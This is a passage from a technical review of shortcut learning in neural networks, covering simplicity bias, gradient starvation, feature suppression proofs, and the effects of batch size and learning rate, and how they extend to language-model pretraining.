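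In another experiment, the networks still used the linear feature and not the slabs, even though the linear feature was less reliable. It carried no information for 10% of the examples, so a rule based on it had a λ of 0.05, while every slab feature was always right. The networks got 98 to almost 100% of the training examples right but only about 95% of new ones. They had memorised most of the exceptions without learning a feature that accounts for them, much like the BERT model of Sagawa and colleagues.

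A feature can also be easy to extract because its signal is strong. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) called this ease *availability* and varied it separately from *predictivity*, the share of examples on which the feature gives the right label (1 − λ). They hid two features in inputs of 100 numbers and scaled one up to make it more available. Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use both to some extent, so they measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than an ideal classifier would.

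When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied too much on the stronger one. They still did so when the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times as strong. Deeper networks were more biased. In pictures where the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the class, an image network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when it was less reliable.

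Linear models showed little of this bias. If someone multiplies a feature by 64, a linear model can divide the matching weight by 64 and make the same predictions. When the classes overlap, as they did here, its loss also has a single lowest point, so long enough training leads to the same rule at any scale. A network with *ReLU* units, the max(0, ·) units of the two-layer formula, could also undo the rescaling, but its loss has many low points, and training may not reach the one that undoes it.

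Hermann and colleagues analysed this difference for very wide two-layer networks, whose training behaves like fitting a weighted sum of fixed functions. In a linear network, only one function matters, so rescaling a feature multiplies the whole prediction by a constant and leaves every classification unchanged. Their approximation of a ReLU network has two functions, one straight and one curved, and rescaling changes their proportions. The network then relies more on the feature with the larger a·μ, where a is the feature's strength and μ is the distance of each class average from the boundary, in standard deviations. For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, μ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the network should rely more on the weaker predictor once its signal is about 1.24 times as strong.

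That formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. It assumes tightly clustered classes and replaces the ReLU network's true function with a quadratic. Also, the first eight derivatives of the sensitivity measure are equal for the two features, and a difference appears only in the ninth.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, give a more direct account of how such a bias starts. They consider two-layer networks whose weights start close to zero. Early in training the outputs are also close to zero, so the units hardly affect one another. A unit whose weights point in direction v grows exponentially, at a rate given by the size of

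G(v) = (1/2n) Σᵢ yᵢ · max(0, v·xᵢ),

where the n examples xᵢ have labels yᵢ of +1 or −1. Units that point where this rate is highest soon dwarf the rest. There are only a few such directions, and they depend on the data and not on the number of units.

The formula shows how availability and reliability combine. Suppose a balanced dataset has two cues. Each cue has the value +a or −a, where a is its strength, and is wrong on a fraction λ of the examples. The fastest-growing direction gives each cue a weight proportional to a(1 − 2λ). This weight multiplies the cue's value, so the cue's effect on the unit is proportional to a²(1 − 2λ). A shortcut with a = 3 and λ = 0.1 therefore has 7.2 times the effect of a perfectly reliable core feature with a = 1, and the unit follows the shortcut wherever the two disagree.

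This covers only the beginning of training, and the counterexamples keep producing gradients afterwards. Whether the counterexamples correct the rule depends partly on feature suppression, in which one feature slows the learning of another. Tsoy and Konstantinov followed training to its end for one family of datasets that no straight line can separate. They proved that if a four-unit network behaves as it did in their simulations, a large network keeps only the four directions it found early.

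They also trained an image network on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, both indicating the same label. At intervals, they fitted a new linear classifier to the network's last layer to see how well it could identify the photograph when the digit no longer matched. Accuracy peaked at about 45%, against about 90% for a network trained on photographs alone, and fell by 8 points late in training. Accuracy fell only when they penalised large weights in the new classifier. Without the penalty, the weights grew much larger instead, so information about the photographs had probably weakened but not disappeared.

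### Short to describe

Another approach treats learning as compression. Suppose that someone has to send the labels of N examples to a person who already has the inputs. The sender can transmit a rule and then the corrections it needs. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a trained network uses the features that make this message shortest:

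total cost = L(p) + N · h(p).

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule p, and h(p) is the average number of bits per label still needed once the receiver has the rule. L(p) is counted only once, while the total number of bits for the labels grows with the dataset.

Suppose an invented task has two equally common labels. A shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and is wrong on one example in ten, so correcting its errors takes −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits per label. An exact rule takes 500 bits to describe and needs no corrections. Guessing needs no rule but requires one bit per label to record the right answers.

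| Examples | Guessing | Shortcut | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 bits | 29 bits | 500 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | 67 bits | 500 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 489 bits | 500 bits |
| 2,000 | 2,000 bits | 958 bits | 500 bits |

The shortcut beats guessing once there are at least 38 examples. The exact rule overtakes the shortcut where 20 + 0.469N = 500, at about 1,023 examples, of which about 102 are counterexamples. If the shortcut is wrong only once in a hundred examples, the crossover moves to about 5,900 examples. Only about 59 of these are counterexamples, because each one takes more bits to encode when the shortcut is more often right.

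Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to specify complex rules, since the model already contains much of what they require. This would fit Tu and colleagues' finding that larger pretrained models learn better from a few counterexamples to the shared-words rule. The number of bits BERT needs for either that rule or the correct one is unknown.

Testing the theory requires measuring a rule's description length, L(p). The shortest possible description is not computable, so Marty and colleagues used *prequential coding*, which estimates the length from how fast a network learns. They shuffled every feature except one, trained new networks on larger and larger sets, and measured how well each predicted the next examples. They estimated L(p) as the total loss in excess of the final network's loss. By this measure, a simple rule is one that a particular kind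 of network learns from few examples, which brings description length close to availability. The test is still not circular, because they measured each feature alone and then predicted which one a network would use when several were present.

Their networks had two hidden layers and classified handwritten digits by whether they were at least 5. In one setting, the digit's colour agreed with the label 75% of the time and its shape always agreed. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on many, and the switch happened near the predicted training-set size. Across settings that varied the reliability and complexity of the features, predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, though, while the theory predicts a jump.

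In the other setting, more data did harm. Shape gave the right answer only 85% of the time, and colour was useless by itself because half the pictures used one colour code and half used the reverse. A pattern along the edge of each picture showed which code applied, but a network had to memorise 100 patterns to use it. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on shape. With more, they switched to combining colour with the memorised patterns, a rule that would fail on any picture with a new pattern. Language models trained on more text could similarly start to use the many slight word cues that Gardner and colleagues expect in large datasets.

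Evidence for the theory is so far limited to small networks and small images, with features that are easy to separate. The noisy slab experiment also challenges it. Shah and colleagues had enough data for their networks to learn the slab features when trained on those alone, yet the networks still used the less reliable linear feature. The dataset may have been too small to reach the crossover. If a much larger dataset gave the same result, the networks would not be learning the shortest description.

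### Common among weight settings

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. If the probability that training ends in a given region of low loss is roughly proportional to the region's size, training will usually produce a function with many settings.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to explain why networks prefer some cues to others in a consistent order. The training pictures showed simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so each cue predicted the label perfectly. In the test pictures, the cues disagreed. A plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all relied mainly on colour, and the order was stable over ten random starts. On photographs of faces, all three relied more on ethnicity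 than gender, and more on gender than age. Those three cues did not fully explain the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

Scimeca and colleagues used two tests to estimate how common each solution was. In the first, they trained a network to use one cue, disturbed its weights, and retrained it on the ambiguous pictures. Networks that had used colour returned to colour even after large disturbances, while those that had used orientation soon switched to colour. In the second, they followed paths of near-zero loss from a colour solution to an orientation solution, and colour remained the dominant cue for most of the way. Both tests are indirect. The first measures where training leads from a given point, so it cannot distinguish the effect of the number of solutions from the effect of gradient descent.

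They connected these results to description length through a bound from earlier work, p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b), where p(f) is the probability of drawing a function f by choosing weights at random, K(f) is the function's complexity, and a and b are constants. The bound falls exponentially as complexity rises. As a stand-in for K, they used the size of the smallest network in one family that could memorise the labels for a cue. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while for orientation even 273,000 were too few. This matches the order of preference, but the disturbance test put shape ahead of size, so the measures agree only roughly.

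More direct evidence comes from untrained networks. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew weights at random and measured how rapidly the resulting functions varied and how well their outputs compressed. Almost all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. An untrained GPT-2 also produced fairly repetitive text. In transformers, some components, such as layer normalisation, bias the network towards simple functions, while the multiplications in attention bias it towards complex ones.

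These counts cannot explain everything that Hermann and colleagues found. Depth made little difference to the bias of untrained ReLU networks but increased it in trained ones. Multiplying a feature by 64 changed what the networks learned, even though the rule that uses the feature remains just as simple in form.

### Is gradient descent the cause?

Each hidden unit in a network applies an *activation function*, such as max(0, ·), to its weighted sum. Teney and colleagues found that replacing this function can change which feature a network uses, which should not happen if gradient descent itself made networks prefer simple features. They used pictures of digits beside a coloured band. With some other activation functions, they could adjust how complex the network's function was before training. Networks that started with low complexity used the colour. At intermediate complexity they became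 much better at reading the digit, and at higher complexity they got worse at it again.

In a later study, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a program to design the activation function. The program repeatedly trained a network with a fixed function, then adjusted about 50 points on that function's curve to improve results on separate test pictures. The pictures joined handwritten digits to photographs. ReLU networks used the digits and identified the photographs no better than chance. With a function designed for photographs, the same kind of network, trained on the same data, relied more on the photographs.

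The designed function did not remove the bias. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone, and with long enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digits. The outer loop also used pictures in which only the photograph gave the answer, so the design process included information about the intended task that ordinary training lacks.

Teney and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the architecture and is not an inevitable effect of SGD. The evidence supports the weaker claim that gradient descent does not have the same preference in every network. Changing the activation function changes the gradients, so it affects the course of training as well as how common simple solutions are. The return to the digits suggests that the course of training matters in its own right. *Neural Redshift* also does not rule out biases from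 gradient descent. An explanation of a shortcut therefore has to specify the network and the training method, because a feature that is easy for one network can be hard for another.

### Measuring simplicity in text

Researchers have mostly measured the simplicity of a language model as a whole. One such measure is *average sensitivity*, the expected change in the output when one token changes. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews evidence that transformers favour functions with low sensitivity. But *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) reports that average sensitivity does not fully explain why GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa rely on a small part of their input, and proposes a different measure. A theory of shortcuts needs a simplicity score for each cue. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) lists several cues that can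 help predict the same word, including memorised phrases, sentence templates, style and topic.

Availability would be the easiest to estimate. Hermann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, of two equally predictive features, image networks usually favour the one that a linear classifier can read more easily from the untrained network. For a language model, one could fit a linear classifier to its internal vectors before fine-tuning. A classifier that detects negation in the hypothesis would be easy to build, but one for entailment could rely on the same shortcut as the model unless its examples were free of the usual cues.

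The same problem affects description length. To measure the description length of the negation rule, one could fine-tune a model on growing sets of sentence pairs in which only negation predicts the label. Measuring it for the core rule requires pairs in which no cue predicts the label, and Eisenstein used a small grammar to show how many conditions such data must meet. The two rules also overlap, because "not" is part of the evidence for a contradiction, whereas Marty and colleagues compared rules that use separate features. Repeating the procedure for pretraining would mean training a large model from scratch many times.

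In the GPT-2 experiment with actors' names, about 72 reviews contained a planted name. Encoding a label takes at most one bit, so the names could save at most 72 bits, and less in practice because the rest of the review already helped to predict the label. Picking one token from GPT-2's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 takes about 16 bits. The compression account can therefore explain this shortcut only if a rule for both names takes at most a few dozen bits. That is possible in a pretrained model, which already represents the names, and the prequential method could check it.

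Weight-space volume is the hardest to apply. Nobody can count the settings of billions of weights, and sampling them at random has a more basic problem with text, because a transformer with random weights has not learned what "not" means. Such samples may show a preference for repetition but are of little use for studying negation. Sampling near the pretrained weights would be more relevant, but it would largely measure what pretraining had already made easy to extract.

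## Feature competition: how one learned cue slows the learning of another

Simplicity bias explains which cue a network learns first, but not why it then learns the others so slowly, even though examples that contradict the first cue keep producing gradients. The usual explanation is feature suppression, in which little gradient remains for learning other cues once one cue fits most of the training examples.

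### How much gradient is left

Suppose a task has two equally common labels, a shortcut that is wrong on a fraction λ of the examples, and a core feature that is always right. At the start of training every margin m is about zero, so the gradient 1/(1 + e^m) is about 1/2, and each example pushes the network towards the core feature with that strength.

Now suppose the network has learned the shortcut as well as the loss rewards, and nothing else. It gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 1 − λ, which corresponds to a margin of

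γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ)

on the examples that the shortcut gets right, and −γ* on the counterexamples. The gradient is then λ on each of the former and 1 − λ on each counterexample. These forces cancel for the shortcut, because the majority pushes its weight up by (1 − λ)·λ in total and the counterexamples push it down by λ·(1 − λ). For the core feature, which is right on both groups, they add up to 2λ(1 − λ). The share of the original push that survives is therefore

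2λ(1 − λ) ÷ 1/2 = 4λ(1 − λ).

For the shared-words rule in MultiNLI, where λ is about 0.11, this gives 39%. At λ = 0.01, it gives 4%. If λ is zero, the shortcut's margin can grow without limit, and the push towards the core feature shrinks to zero.

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives the same factor for a network in which one part has learned the shortcut and the rest still outputs almost zero. Its λ is the share of examples on which the cue is right, the opposite of the convention here, but the formula is the same.

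### Gradient starvation

The name for this effect comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They considered a class in which every example contains feature A and a fraction q also contain feature B. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. If α and β measure how strongly a hidden unit has learned A and B, and z is the unit's output weight, then

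α′ = q·z/(1 + e^(z(α+β))) + (1 − q)·z/(1 + e^(zα))

β′ = q·z/(1 + e^(z(α+β))),

where the dash means the rate of change. The rate for B has α in its denominator, so B's growth slows as the network learns A. They proved that if training stops once the network is 99.99% confident on examples with A alone, and B occurs in a tenth of the class, the network will be at most 72% confident on an example with B alone.

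Rarity accounts for much of that gap, since A grows at least ten times as fast as B at every moment. Competition affects what happens with further training. Without A, the exponent would contain only β, and the network would keep learning B until its predictions from B were confident too.

In one experiment, researchers brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture in the training set. A network trained on these pictures perfectly classified new ones with the same alteration, but got only 43.2% of unaltered ones right. The researchers concluded that the most frequent feature had starved the rest. Brightness is also much easier to extract than the shape of an ear, so the experiment does not separate starvation from simplicity bias.

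Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the first general definition. They studied very wide networks, whose output stays close to a linear function of the weights throughout training. Such a network's features are fixed directions in the data, each with a strength s that depends on the data and the initial weights. Let z*ⱼ be the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i *starves* feature j if

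dz*ⱼ / d(sᵢ²) < 0,

meaning that strengthening feature i would leave the trained network relying less on feature j. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy when two features have unequal strengths and the examples mix them slightly, with the stronger feature starving the weaker.

Their demonstration used two classes of points in a plane, shaped like interlocking crescents. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that followed both. When the researchers moved the classes slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the same network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, dropout and other optimisers did not restore the curved boundary.

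Penalising large outputs did. The penalty keeps margins from growing, so examples the network already gets right continue to produce gradients. The result is good evidence for the mechanism because the penalty acts on the quantity that is supposed to cause the starvation.

The theorem has two limits as an account of shortcuts. It describes the end result of training with a penalty on large weights, but not how long a feature takes to learn. It also cannot describe a network that has to build its core feature during training, because the theorem's features are fixed from the start.

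### A proof for a network that builds its own features

LaBonte and Muthukumar removed the second limit. Each of their inputs is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a function called exclusive or (*XOR*). Neither number predicts the label by itself, just as neither the verb nor the adjective does in Eisenstein's balanced reviews. The third number equals the label except on a fraction λ of examples, and the remaining d − 3 are noise.

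They train both layers of a two-layer network on a fresh batch of examples at every step. For each hidden unit, let w_s be its weight on the shortcut and w_c the size of its weights in the direction useful for XOR. The step size is η and the initial size of the weights is θ. Early in training these grow as

change in |w_s| ≈ η(|w_s| + θ)

change in w_c ≲ η·w_c + ηθ·(log d)^C/√d,

up to constant factors, where C is a constant. Both weights grow exponentially, and nothing suppresses the core feature yet. It falls behind because of the last term in each line, which gives the shortcut a head start of roughly √d. Shah and colleagues found the same factor between their linear and banded features.

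The reason is again cancellation. If the first two inputs have no effect on whether a unit is active, their four combinations push its weights in directions that cancel, and the unit learns nothing about XOR. It learns about XOR only from examples in which those inputs determine whether it is active, which are about 1/√d of all examples when the weights are small and random. In contrast, every example that activates the unit helps it learn the shortcut.

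The proof divides training into phases. In the first, which lasts only about √(log d)/(η√d) steps, each unit's shortcut weight takes the sign of its output weight. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the shortcut weight grows exponentially for about (log log d)/η steps. By the end, the network's answer on a typical input is the value of the third number.

Most of training comes after that. Let γ be the average margin that the shortcut produces, and let s(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)). The growth equations become

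change in w_s ≈ η·w_s·(1 − λ − s(γ))

change in w_c ≲ η·e^(−γ)·max(w_s²)·w_c + a term of order ηθ/(√d·log d),

where the maximum is over the hidden units. The first equation slows the shortcut as its margin grows and would halt it at γ = γ*, the balance point calculated above. The second contains the suppression. Its factor e^(−γ) falls from 0.37 at a margin of 1 to less than 0.01 at a margin of 5, which more than offsets the growth of w_s². The shortcut therefore slows itself and the core feature together, but by then it is far ahead.

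By the theorem, after about log(d)/η steps, accuracy tends to 1 as d grows on examples where the shortcut is right, and to 0 on examples where it is wrong. (For one range of initial weights, the number of steps is slightly smaller.) Without the shortcut, a comparable amount of training would be enough to learn XOR.

This holds only if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows. The shortcut's margin reaches about log log d by the end of training, where e^(−γ) is about 1/log d. If λ were larger than that, the margin would pass its balance point and the shortcut would stop growing, but the proof requires it to keep growing. So the theorem covers only shortcuts whose counterexamples become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. It also covers only a fixed length of training, and does not show whether the network would learn XOR later.

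### How long the core feature takes to catch up

There is no full proof when λ is a constant, such as one in ten. LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and an idealised calculation. The calculation replaces the network with a single unit, makes the steps infinitely small, and sets the unit's output weight equal in size to its shortcut weight. The shortcut weight starts at its balance point, √γ*, and the core weight starts at a small value, w₀. Time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

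The core weight then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ)·γ*.

The factor 2λ(1 − λ) is the surviving gradient from before. The factor γ* is the square of the unit's output weight, which enters because a unit with a larger effect on the output receives larger gradients. The core weight overtakes the shortcut weight at

τ* = log(√γ*/w₀)/R.

The table gives the results for w₀ = 0.001.

| λ | Shortcut margin γ* | Share of core gradient left, 4λ(1 − λ) | Growth rate R | Time to overtake |
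|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 96% | 0.19 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 64% | 0.44 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 36% | 0.40 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 4% | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.4% | 0.014 | 571 |

Making counterexamples ten times rarer, from λ = 0.1 to 0.01, multiplies the delay by about four and a half. The next tenfold reduction multiplies it by almost seven. The initial weight matters less because it enters only through a logarithm. Reducing it from a thousandth to a millionth raises the delay at λ = 0.1 from 18 to 36.

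In this model, the network always comes to rely on the core feature more than the shortcut if it trains long enough. That fits the slow rise in accuracy on HANS that Tu and colleagues observed. Whether a network ends up with the shortcut can therefore depend on when training stops.

The first row shows a flaw in the idealisation. At λ = 0.4 the shortcut barely predicts the label and hardly reduces the core gradient, yet the core feature takes twice as long to learn as at λ = 0.2. This is because the calculation ties the unit's output weight to its shortcut weight, so a weak shortcut leaves the unit with little influence on the output and small gradients. In a real network, other units can learn the core feature independently of the shortcut. The formula is therefore useful only for small λ, and even there the trend is more reliable than the exact times.

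The calculation also leaves out the effect of the growing core weight on the margins. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that this effect changes the crossing time only by an amount that does not depend on w₀. Extending the calculation from one unit to many is an open problem.

Their simulations support the general picture. They used inputs of 100 numbers, ten hidden units and batches of 5,000 examples. With small λ, the core feature stayed suppressed for the whole run. With large enough λ, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, several units learned XOR around step 500, and accuracy on the counterexamples eventually reached 100%.

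### Learned but outvoted

In those simulations, different units learned XOR and the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues had reported the same split in 2024. Most of their experiments used *parity* functions, which multiply a chosen set of +1 and −1 inputs. XOR is essentially the parity of two inputs, and parities of more inputs are much harder to learn. In one typical setting, the shortcut was a parity of four inputs and the core feature a parity of ten.

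Some hidden units developed weights on the shortcut's inputs early and kept them, while others developed weights on the core inputs later. Even when the shortcut was right on 99% of examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. As counterexamples became rarer, the delay changed little until a threshold, then rose steeply. The factor 4λ(1 − λ) is similarly nearly flat around λ = 0.5 and falls quickly as λ approaches zero.

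A network does not always learn the shortcut before the core feature, even though that was the order in the XOR result. Qiu and colleagues also tried *staircase* functions, in which learning the simple parts helps with the harder ones, and the network learned both features at the same time. Several methods for removing shortcuts stop training early and treat the examples the network still gets wrong as the counterexamples. On the staircase data, this did not reliably identify the counterexamples.

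Learning the core feature did not erase the shortcut, unless the shortcut had been a weak one, right only about 60% of the time. The loss explains why. Suppose the core feature gives every example a margin γ_c and the shortcut adds or subtracts γ_s. The average loss is

(1 − λ)·log(1 + e^(−γ_c − γ_s)) + λ·log(1 + e^(−γ_c + γ_s)).

For any large but finite γ_c, the loss is lowest when γ_s is about ½·log((1 − λ)/λ), half the margin that the shortcut had on its own. At λ = 0.01 that is 2.3. Extra confidence on the majority of examples still lowers cross-entropy, and the shortcut is an easy way to supply it. The network will answer most inputs correctly, but the shortcut can still determine its answer when the core feature gives only a weak signal.

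A network can therefore fail an OOD test such as HANS even though it has learned the core feature, because the shortcut outweighs it. A poor score alone doesn't show that the core feature is missing. Qiu and colleagues refitted only the final layer on balanced data, in which the shortcut did not predict the label. Accuracy on the counterexamples rose, mainly because the refitted layer gave less weight to the shortcut units. The improvement was largest early in training, when the core feature was present but still weak.

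### Does training in small batches help?

The XOR theory and most of Qiu and colleagues' experiments use fresh examples at every step, so the network cannot memorise the exceptions. With a fixed training set it can, and each exception stops producing a gradient once memorised. Sagawa and colleagues' BERT model fitted the exceptions without finding a rule for them, and may therefore have lost the gradient it needed to learn the core feature. The shortcut would then suppress the core feature permanently, whereas the XOR theory predicts only a delay.

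Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, give an account that allows for memorisation. They argue that calculating each gradient from the whole training set favours the shortcut, while using small random batches favours the core feature. This seems to conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose network also trains on batches but learns the shortcut.

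Li and colleagues treat training as a game in which the examples are players. An example plays the "core" strategy if its gradient mainly trains the part of the network that detects the core feature, and the "shortcut" strategy if it mainly trains the other part. An example's payoff is how much its own loss falls after an update. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and examples occasionally switch strategies at random.

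Two outcomes are stable, all examples playing core or all playing shortcut. If the network has already learned much of the shortcut, learning more of it reduces the loss by less, so all examples would do better if they all played core. But an example that switches alone does badly, because the rest of the training set moves the weights in a direction that does not help it. With full-batch training, payoffs depend on the average over all examples, and Li and colleagues prove that the population settles on the shortcut, provided the shortcut's lead over the core feature is not too large.

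With small batches, a few examples that play the core strategy can land in the same batch, where they are no longer outnumbered. Li and colleagues prove that for a large enough training set, the population then settles on the core strategy if it has the higher payoff when everyone plays it.

The two theories start from different assumptions.

| | LaBonte and Muthukumar | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
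| Starting point | Small random weights | Separate core and shortcut parts already exist |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| Data | Fresh examples at every step | A fixed training set, with memorisation of noise |
| Counterexamples | Vanishingly rare | No such condition |
| Batches | Large enough to make sampling noise negligible | Small batches, whose randomness drives the result |
| What the proof follows | Network weights | A simplified game that stands in for training |

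Batch size matters most. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem requires batches much larger than d·(log d)⁶/θ². Taken literally, that threshold is nearly ten billion examples for the 100 inputs and θ = 0.01 of their simulations, although the simulations worked with 5,000. Batches larger than the threshold give almost the same gradient as the full distribution, which in the game's terms is full-batch training. Li and colleagues also predict the shortcut in that case, so the two results agree on large batches and can both hold.

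The XOR theorem is better supported than the game as a description of training. The theorem derives a network's behaviour from its weights and data. The game assumes that a core part, which the XOR network takes so long to develop, already exists. It also assumes that examples switch between two strategies according to payoff, a rule that no one has derived from gradient descent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the batches in their model correspond only approximately to real ones, because they divide up an "effective" number of examples.

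Their experiment used handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time. After training on the full batch, the examples' gradients still grouped by colour. With batches of 128, they grouped by digit, and accuracy on new examples from the same source was slightly higher, at 98.06% compared with 97.10%. In another comparison, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour. These results support the predicted direction but not necessarily the game as its explanation, because a smaller batch also means more updates per pass through the data, which by itself gives a slow feature more time to be learned.

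A smaller batch also doesn't change the average gradient. At λ = 0.001, only about one in eight batches of 128 examples contains a counterexample. Each counterexample has more weight in a smaller batch, but the longer gaps between batches that contain one exactly offset this. Any benefit must come from how a network responds to noisy updates, which the XOR theory leaves out. According to the XOR paper, very small batches and repeated examples would require different methods of proof.

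### Large learning rates

The evidence for an effect of the learning rate, the step size η, is broader. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained several kinds of network on artificial and natural images with known shortcuts, usually until the network fitted all its training examples. Higher learning rates consistently improved accuracy on tests where the shortcut was uninformative, until training broke down at very high rates. Across the settings they compared, raising the learning rate worked at least as well as changing the batch size, penalising large weights or using a loss designed for hard examples.

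Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. Large steps make a network's weights and outputs grow quickly. If the network still relies on the shortcut at that stage, it assigns very high confidence to the wrong answer on the counterexamples. They prove that as such a network's outputs grow, the loss on the counterexamples comes to exceed the loss on the other examples by an exponentially growing factor.

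With λ = 0.1 and the shortcut at its balance point, counterexamples make up a tenth of the data but account for 71% of the loss. Doubling every output raises their share to 98%, but the push towards the core feature, measured as the gradient with respect to the margin, falls from 0.18 to 0.11 because the gradient on a single example can never exceed 1. The push on the shortcut changes more. The two groups' gradients cancelled at the balance point, but after the doubling the counterexamples outweigh the other examples nine to one, so training lowers the shortcut weight. A large learning rate may therefore help mainly by weakening the shortcut, which suppresses learning of the core feature.

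This fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's explanation of how XOR can recover when λ is constant. They suggest that the shortcut overshoots its balance point and then shrinks, so it suppresses XOR less. Their crossing-time formula doesn't capture this, because with infinitely small steps the shortcut approaches the balance point without overshooting. In practice, the time to overtake may depend on the learning rate in ways the formula leaves out.

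The evidence for the mechanism is a correlation: networks did better on the unbiased tests if counterexamples made up a larger share of the loss at some point in training. Barsbey and colleagues say their account is far from a complete explanation. The model they tested that most resembled a language model was a pretrained vision transformer, fine-tuned on photographs of faces with the AdamW optimiser. It also relied less on the shortcut at higher learning rates.

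## From two-layer classifiers to next-token prediction: which premises still hold

The proofs so far concern small networks that choose between two labels. Extending them to the pretraining of a language model takes an argument with five premises:

1. The training text contains a cue that usually gives the right continuation.
2. The network can use this cue more easily than the core feature.
3. It therefore learns the cue first.
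4. Once it has learned the cue, the core feature gets too little gradient to develop.
5. Nothing later in training reverses this.

LaBonte and Muthukumar build the first two premises into their data and prove the third and fourth. Their theorem covers a fixed length of training, so it neither proves nor disproves the fifth.

### How often a cue misleads in ordinary text

Text is full of cues that help predict the next token. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, report figures for the Pile, a large text collection used to train EleutherAI's Pythia language models. Uncertainty about the next token is 2.89 bits per byte if one knows only how common each token is, and 2.04 if one also knows the previous token. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data,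 and Scale*, cite an earlier finding that rules based on short word sequences can reproduce a model's top choice 68 to 79% of the time.

It is much less clear how often such cues mislead. Researchers do not seem to have measured λ for any particular cue in a web-scale corpus, and even defining it takes care. For example, predicting the most common word after "the" is usually wrong, but often nothing in the text would have revealed the right word. Such errors do not help a model learn a core feature.

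Suppose a model predicts as well as a cue c allows, giving each possible next token y the probability p(y | c). Let s be the value of the core feature. Averaged over all contexts with the same c and s, gradient descent then changes the model's score for y in proportion to

p(y | c, s) − p(y | c).

Training pushes the model towards the core feature by as much as the feature would change the prediction. Random variation in what people write averages out.

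For text, the useful version of λ counts only the cue's misses that the core feature would have prevented. If there are two possible continuations, the cue disagrees with the core feature in a fraction δ of contexts, and writers depart from the core feature at random in a fraction ε, then this λ is δ. The share of the original push that survives is 4δ(1 − δ), whatever the value of ε. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.3, the cue gives the wrong continuation 30.4% of the time. Using that figure as λ would give a surviving share of 85%, but the true share is 4%. So the push can mostly disappear even when the loss never nears zero.

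Having many possible tokens does not change this share either. If "is" or "are" comes next in only a fifth of the contexts, the push towards the right verb form is a fifth as strong both before and after the model learns the cue, so learning takes longer, but the cue suppresses the core feature by the same proportion. Li and colleagues also found that randomness in the data can keep a shortcut dominant in small image networks.

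A larger corpus does supply more counterexamples. A cue that occurs once in a million tokens occurs a million times in a trillion, so even δ = 0.001 leaves about a thousand counterexamples. A cue that occurs only a few hundred times may have none. The XOR theorem requires counterexamples to become vanishingly rare, so it may apply better to rare cues than to common ones. However, LaBonte and Muthukumar need that condition only to prove the suppression. The shortcut leads early in training at any constant λ below one half, so premise 3 rests on weaker assumptions than premise 4.

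### Short word sequences come first

The best evidence from language models concerns *distributional simplicity bias*, the tendency to learn low-order statistics of the data before higher-order ones. For text, a statistic's order is the number of tokens it involves. An *n-gram* is a sequence of n tokens, so a unigram model records only how common each token is, and a bigram model records how often each token follows any given token.

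Belrose and colleagues motivate the bias by writing the average loss as a sum of terms, one for each statistic of the data. The terms for higher-order statistics start out small, so gradient descent should at first reduce the loss mainly through the low-order ones. This argument is heuristic, but they did prove that n-gram frequencies are the textual counterpart of means, covariances and higher moments, which connects the language experiments to earlier ones on images.

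To test it, they generated text from unigram and bigram models of the Pile, and from 3-gram and 4-gram models of part of it. They then measured the loss of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on this text, using copies saved throughout training. Bigram text is gibberish in which each pair of neighbouring tokens is plausible, so a model that has learned only pair frequencies should predict it about as well as possible.

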